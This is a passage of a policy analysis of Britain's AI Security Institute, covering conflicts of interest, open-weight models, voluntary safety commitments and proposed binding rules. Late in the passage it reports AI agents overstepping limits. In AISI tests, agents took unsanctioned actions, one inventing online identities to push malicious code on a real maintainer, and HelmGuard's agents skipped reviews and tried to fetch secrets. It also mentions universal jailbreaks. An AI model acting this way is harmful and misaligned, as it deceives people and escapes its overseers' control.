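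People also move between government and the developers. A tester who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left it may judge former colleagues generously. The public examples more often involve people connected to AISI than its testers. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute when he was prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official advice on his appointment, noted that the government had signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

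Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government what assessment of conflicts of interest it had made before agreeing to this. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Clifford's appointment shows that Anthropic can hire people who know how the government thinks about AI, which gives the company a kind of access to government. It does not show that AISI changed a finding.

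Defenders of the arrangement reply that companies are candid with AISI because it can't punish them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave it internal policies, live classifier scores and models with safeguards removed. A company facing a regulator that could fine it would have its lawyers review each disclosure, and might supply only what the law required. On this view, AISI gives up some public criticism in exchange for a much better look at the models. The Commons business committee accepted part of this reasoning, since it wanted the new regulator to be separate from AISI.

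The reply is persuasive about what testers learn, but less so about what they do with it. Developers' own accounts suggest that AISI is blunt in private, but it could be blunt with OpenAI's engineers and still be gentle in public. Any softening would show mainly in what AISI publishes, what it asks developers to change, and how hard it pushes when they refuse.

AISI's recent publications are fairly critical. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, it warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported. But AISI was criticising the industry as a whole, and it published the letter because the prime minister asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street. Its reports on named models are better evidence. ITPro noted that AISI had published findings of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI then published the critical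 report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the news of the American request, when it had an obvious reason to keep OpenAI friendly.

The argument that AISI has softened therefore rests on its incentives, not on a documented case of it withholding or toning down a finding. AISI deliberately omits some information, such as the details of attacks and the names of some systems. Security is a good reason to omit the attack details and may be a good reason to omit the names. Proof of self-censorship would probably have to come from an early draft or a former tester, and non-disclosure agreements discourage both, so the lack of proof is only weak reassurance.

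Outsiders could instead look for patterns, such as whether AISI takes longer to publish bad results than good ones, whether its conclusions are milder than those of other testers who examined the same model, or whether it treats companies whose cooperation it needs differently from others. AISI named two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in a comparison of hacking ability, and it needed no permission to test either. If it regularly named such models while leaving American ones anonymous, that would suggest caution towards its partners. Its reports on Mythos and Astra are evidence against such a habit.

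AISI could reduce the temptation by deciding before each test what it will publish and when, so that nobody has to decide after seeing the results. It could require staff to wait before joining a developer whose models they have tested, though this would make it harder to recruit people who already accept lower pay. A small group of MPs could read unpublished findings in confidence and report whether the public versions were fair.

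The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, citing media reports, described an earlier government plan to make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The change would have made AISI freer to publish findings that embarrass ministers, for example while they are courting a company's investment, but AISI would still have depended on the company for access.

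### Developers outside the agreements

The publicly described early-access agreements are mostly with American companies and Google DeepMind, but some of the most widely copied models come from China. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of these models to speed their adoption around the world. Britain could therefore come to depend on models that its institute has not seen before their release.

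It is also unclear whether some American developers give AISI early access. In January 2026 the government declined to say whether xAI and Meta had done so. MPs questioned Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), but this does not show whether Meta had shared a particular model.

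An institute can still learn a lot from an open-weight model after its release. It can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, read the activations, and fine-tune the model to remove its refusal training. This is deeper access than AISI is known to have to any American company's flagship model, and it requires no confidentiality agreement. But AISI can't learn from the weights what data the developer used or what the developer plans to build next, and it can't get a flaw fixed before the public has the model.

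Testing open-weight models helps governments estimate when these models will match the abilities of closed ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the newer gap holds, open-weight models with similar skills will appear between January and April 2027. The gap may change, but even a rough date helps hospitals and banks judge how long they have to repair their systems. AISI's early access to American models therefore also helps it predict what Chinese models will later be able to do.

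Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours in June because the model ran on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but the old one still works on every computer that holds it. Filters don't help much, because a user can leave them out, and the developer can't see or ban someone who runs the model at home. The committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

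Testing before release is therefore worth more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. If AISI finds a flaw in a hosted model a month after launch, the public has been exposed for that month and remains exposed until the flaw is repaired, whereas exposure to a flaw in an open-weight model has no end date. Yet Britain has the least influence with the developers for which early testing would matter most. A Chinese company may see little reason to show an unreleased model to a British government body that works closely with Washington.

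AISI could offer to test such a developer's model for only one danger, such as help with biological weapons, and let the developer keep the results private unless it publishes the weights without fixing a flaw the test found. A company that wants foreign businesses to trust its models might accept. China has also formed an institute, which could exchange testing methods with AISI without either side sharing models. If neither approach works, AISI can test each model on the day of its release and warn the people most likely to be attacked.

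A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that the companies' defences would not stop a hostile state from taking their models, as Butcher reported. A thief could strip out the safeguards that AISI had spent months helping to strengthen. AISI therefore has reason to ask both how well a model refuses dangerous requests and how well its developer protects the weights.

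## What binding rules add and what they cost

An institute that relies on voluntary access can lose it whenever a developer or a foreign government changes its mind. Many MPs therefore want a law that would entitle Britain to see new models. Such a law could give the state several different powers, though some AI laws grant very few.

### Five powers compared

To force an unwilling developer to make a model safer, a government might need to see the model, demand documents about it, require a fix, delay or stop the release, and punish the developer if it disobeys. The table compares the two institutes with three laws. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

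| Power | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the model | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes (Article 92) | No | No |
| Demand documents | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes (Article 91) | Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
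| Require a fix | No | No | Yes (Article 93) | No | No |
| Delay or stop a release | No | No | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | No | No |
| Punish | No | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk (a large-scale danger posed by the most capable models), Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Article 93 then lets it require the developer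 to fix the model, or take the model off the European market.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, giving a misleading answer, or ignoring an order to reduce a risk. AISI cannot fine developers, so it can only ask again when one gives it an incomplete answer.

Even so, developers can release a model without the Commission's permission. The Commission can order measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and the model may have been on sale for months by then. In the meantime, the Act relies on standing duties. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* notes that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing those risks, protect their models from attack, and report serious incidents promptly.

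The two American state laws mainly require developers to publish and report information. In California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. California's attorney general can now sue a company that breaks its framework, which was previously only a promise. But the company writes the framework, so a developer with a lax one can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

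The American fines are also small. In the earlier invented example, a developer had to decide whether to make a £20 million fix, and an extra $1 million penalty would rarely have changed that decision. The publicity from a lawsuit would have more effect than the penalty itself.

The CAISI column may understate what Washington can do. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the Trump administration's framework for frontier models a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not released the framework, so the public did not know which models it covered or who had access to the text. A developer may treat such a system as binding, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply it fairly.

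### How well developers keep voluntary promises

A law would add little if developers reliably kept their promises. The most careful measurement of whether they do is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examines eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments, protect their models' weights and reward outsiders who report flaws.

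The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

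| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The seven companies that signed first also scored higher than the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's existing business.

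The weakest area was the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower one can be right, because even if the other five companies each scored two-thirds, the average across all 16 would be 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outside reports of flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

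Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing non-public information with government, the indicator closest to an institute's work, because they had signed agreements giving the US institute access to their models. They were also the only companies to show that their testing covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. The other 14 companies had made the same promises, although some hardly develop frontier models and had little to show a government.

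The study measures what companies disclosed, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. A company that protects its weights well has good reasons not to publish the details. Every company reported what its models can do, but doing so also advertises the models, so a high score does not prove that the promise changed anything. The scoring was also generous in places, since a company got credit for a helpful step even if it was doing something else that undermined it.

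Wang and colleagues found little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory AI rules work better, and it would be useful to run the same test on companies under a legal duty. Their recommendations would improve either kind of rule. They want commitments to state exactly what counts as fulfilment and to apply only to companies for which they make sense. They also want a public report, perhaps after six months, on what each company did and whether it changed its conduct or was already doing what it promised.

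The promises made at the Seoul summit in 2024 are more demanding. As the Tony Blair Institute summarised them, 16 companies pledged to assess the risks of their models throughout development and use, define which risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below those limits, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. Outsiders can easily count the published frameworks (there were four when Buhl and colleagues wrote). They will find it much harder to know whether a company would stop when a model crossed its limit, because the company sets the limit, measures the model, and may revise the framework before a model reaches the limit.

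On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Two months is too short to judge compliance. The external auditors could provide the checking that the 2023 commitments lacked, but only if the public learns what they find.

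### What Europe's powers have obtained

In August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began, the Commission used the mildest of them, requests for information. These requests can reveal a poorly designed test or a missing safeguard, but they yield only documents and answers, and testers need access to a model to learn how it behaves. The EU's code of practice also commits its signatories to send the Commission a report on a model's risks, generally by the time they release the model.

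European officials have had less success getting access to the models themselves. The best-known example is Mythos 5, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got about three months after Anthropic's approved customers did. Most of the talks that secured this access took place before the Commission could fine anyone.

ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which came out a month after the powers took effect. This is weak evidence against the law, because ENISA does not hold the Commission's powers and the Commission does not appear to have invoked Article 92 to demand the model. The Commission might have struggled to do so, because the Act applies to developers that put models on the European market and Anthropic had not given 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. Europe has the strongest legal powers over frontier models of any government outside the US and China, but there is no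 public case of it using them to obtain a model before release.

Binding rules may also make developers slower to release models. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU, compared with the United States. The figure for Britain was 7%, and Smith blames "regulatory friction" there too. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so other factors, such as data protection rules or the developers' own commercial plans, must explain many of the delays. If those factors affect the EU equally, the AI Act accounts for at most the other four percentage points. The percentages also count a model released a week late the same as one never released.

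### Britain's promised bill

In September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute understood from press reports that Britain's science ministry was drafting a bill to turn developers' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. More than two years later, Britain still has no such law. Reluctance is not the only reason, because some of the commitments would be hard to translate into law, as the think tank warned at the time. A company can promise to respect a limit it has set for itself, but legislators who want to enforce that limit have to decide whether it is the right one.

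The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, and MPs and peers have tried to add much broader powers over AI to it. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported him. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court.

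Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar switch in the House of Lords. According to TechRadar, the government rejected it, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on a switch, since a minister could close a data centre in Britain, but most of the models that AISI worries about run on American servers. A switch could still be worth having, because a dangerous system might one day run in a British data centre.

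Other peers wanted to change who regulates. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI. It also describes Lord Birt's proposal for a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which he made because the bill covers only 12 sectors. The government opposed a single regulator.

Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in early September that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. The following month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable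 and no obligation on developers. She said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even mandatory incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply to the victims of an incident rather than to AI companies.

### The October clause

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

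Commentators disagree widely about how much power the clause gives. Smith thinks the government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise them if they refused. On her reading, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could count as one of that company's critical suppliers and fall within the law. She also objected that Parliament had only a few days to examine such a large change.

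In *Cyber security*, Miller thinks the clause does too little. He reads it as letting the government gather information after an incident where somebody has lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. His company, HelmGuard, found its own agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from a live system. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident, and a firm in the same position could choose whether to report it to the government. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

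The two readings are closer than they seem. Much depends on secondary legislation that ministers haven't yet written, so the clause could support either a modest reporting scheme or wide powers over suppliers. But on Miller's reading, the clause would help the government find out why an agent had already caused damage, and AISI could not use it to see an unreleased model. On Smith's reading, the government could test a foreign developer's model, but only once the model had become important to a British service, which generally means after its release.

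### The Commons committee's regulator

Two parliamentary committees wanted something much more ambitious. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Its concerns included discrimination and privacy, which AISI set aside when it changed its name in 2025.

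The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier models in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. It found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, and nine of them correspond fairly closely to the powers in the table above:

- To see a model, Britain lacks statutory access (gap II) and independent verification of what developers claim (III).
- To get documents, it lacks mandatory safety evidence before release (V) and mandatory reports of incidents (VI). Employees who might reveal what the documents leave out have too little protection (X).
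- To delay or stop a model, it lacks power to restrict or halt deployment (VII). It also lacks sufficient controls on training, containment and use inside the company (IV), and enough safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse (VIII).
- To punish, or to compensate victims, it lacks adequate rules on liability and redress (IX).

The remaining gap, which the committee put first, is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are unacceptable, and the other powers depend on that definition. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a regulator can't sensibly ban a model over a jailbreak unless the law distinguishes tolerable weaknesses from intolerable ones.

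The committee wants ministers to set the limits, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce them. According to the Society for Computers & Law, this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would also need a new assessment for any material change to a system, including updates such as Mythos 5.1, which AISI currently sees only if the developer chooses to share them.

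The biggest thing binding rules add is the power to pause training. AISI has no access to training, and the EU's powers mostly concern models that are on the market or about to be. A regulator that stopped a training run could prevent a danger that no later filter would remove. But it would need to know that the run was happening, and most frontier training takes place in other countries.

Writing the rules would be hard even for models used in Britain. In tests in late July, AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a law would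 have to specify whether developers must submit the bare model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Testing only the bare model could miss this behaviour, but every new set of tools would arguably create another agent to test.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should have a legal basis and independence from ministers but no power to regulate, because that power would make developers stop treating it as a trusted technical partner. The Institute's paper, written with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, compared AISI to Britain's National Physical Laboratory and America's NIST, whose authority comes from technical skill. Under the proposal, companies would remain responsible for showing that their models were safe, perhaps by hiring private evaluators, and AISI would develop the methods those evaluators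 used. The paper left open the possibility of a separate regulator later.

The paper said that the frontier models of the time posed limited security risks, and concluded that restrictive rules were not yet justified. That part of the case is weaker now, because by the summer of 2026 developers' AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The argument about trust has held up better, given how much developers have shown AISI in private.

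However, the think tank's own plan would put some strain on that trust. It wanted AISI to share relevant information with other regulators, partly so that they could hold developers to their safety commitments. A developer that expects its candid answers to reach a regulator will be careful about what it tells AISI, even if another body issues the penalties. The Commons committee's plan has the same difficulty. Aviation suggests a partial solution. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of crashes without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. A law could similarly let AISI pass on findings of grave danger but keep a developer's ordinary admissions and working documents to itself.

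ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, takes the opposite view. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator whose board could order a model shut down. The group argues that leading scientists and even the heads of AI companies have warned of human extinction, and that Britain has no enforceable rules to manage the danger. It says it chose AISI because the government has already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. A second expert body would also take time to build.

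ControlAI proposes separate licences for training a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, for large data centres, and for applications built on licensed models. The threshold for data centres is 10^17 operations per second, roughly what a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. Running at full capacity, a centre at that threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to train a model that required a licence. The rule would therefore cover many operators who pose no risk of training such a model by themselves, although it would also cover a developer that spread its training over several small sites.

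The proposed prohibitions would have greater effects. One would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Developers already use AI to help build their next models, so most would have to change how they work or leave Britain. ControlAI might consider that a success, but Britain would have less to inspect if developers left. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that ControlAI also drafted the bill to prohibit superintelligence that Sobel introduced in September.

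The government has accepted neither proposal. According to eWEEK, Narayan told MPs in July that legislation could eventually form part of its approach, and noted that AISI already saw recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That was a fair defence of the voluntary system at the time, but Anthropic withheld a model less than two months later. Ministers have since prioritised an international agreement. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, the Associated Press reported, so Britain could wait a long time for an agreement. The Commons committee insisted that international negotiations must not delay domestic safeguards.

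A rise in AI-assisted attacks may bring binding rules sooner. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The same day, he offered companies AISI's help with evaluation but did not announce a duty to accept it.

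### Would a right of access have worked in September 2026?

In September, developers withheld models from AISI at the White House's request. That request makes the episode a good test of the case for law. Would the developers still have withheld the models if Parliament had already given AISI a right to examine frontier models before release, with fines like Europe's?

The right would probably have achieved nothing in the case of Mythos 5.1. A British law can attach conditions to selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't selling this one there. Parliament could claim power over models that a company keeps in America, on the grounds that they might be used to attack Britain, but it would have no practical way to make the company hand one over.

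Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna are a harder case. If the companies withheld them from AISI while selling them to British customers, as the reports Kelly cites suggest, a British court could have fined them under a binding rule. The largest European-style fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about eleven days' revenue. The US government could have repeated its June order against Anthropic, which lasted almost three weeks. A developer that had to defy one of the two governments would probably still have defied Britain.

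It could also have obeyed both by not selling in Britain until AISI had tested the models. If the law gave AISI 30 days, and the White House dropped its objection on 11 October, AISI would have finished around 10 November, and British customers would have received Opus 5.5 seven weeks after Americans did. Meanwhile, British hospitals and banks would have had to defend themselves with older models, while criminals abroad could use the new ones. AISI would also have tested the models only after their release in the United States, too late to get a flaw fixed before anyone could exploit it.

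A legal right might have helped earlier. The White House made a request, and a company can resist a request more easily if it can reply that complying would break an ally's law. American officials might also have hesitated to ask. But they might equally have treated the British law as a trade barrier, or replaced the request with an order. According to Conner, it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework already prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British statute would conflict with American rules, and the two governments would have to settle the matter between themselves. They more or less did this without a statute in October, when Narayan lobbied the White House.

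A right of access would be much more useful against a developer that refuses for its own reasons. No foreign government would punish such a company for cooperating, so it would weigh only the burden of testing against a fine and the loss of its British customers. Ministers could require early testing of any model that xAI or Meta wanted to sell in Britain. The government has not confirmed that either company cooperates.
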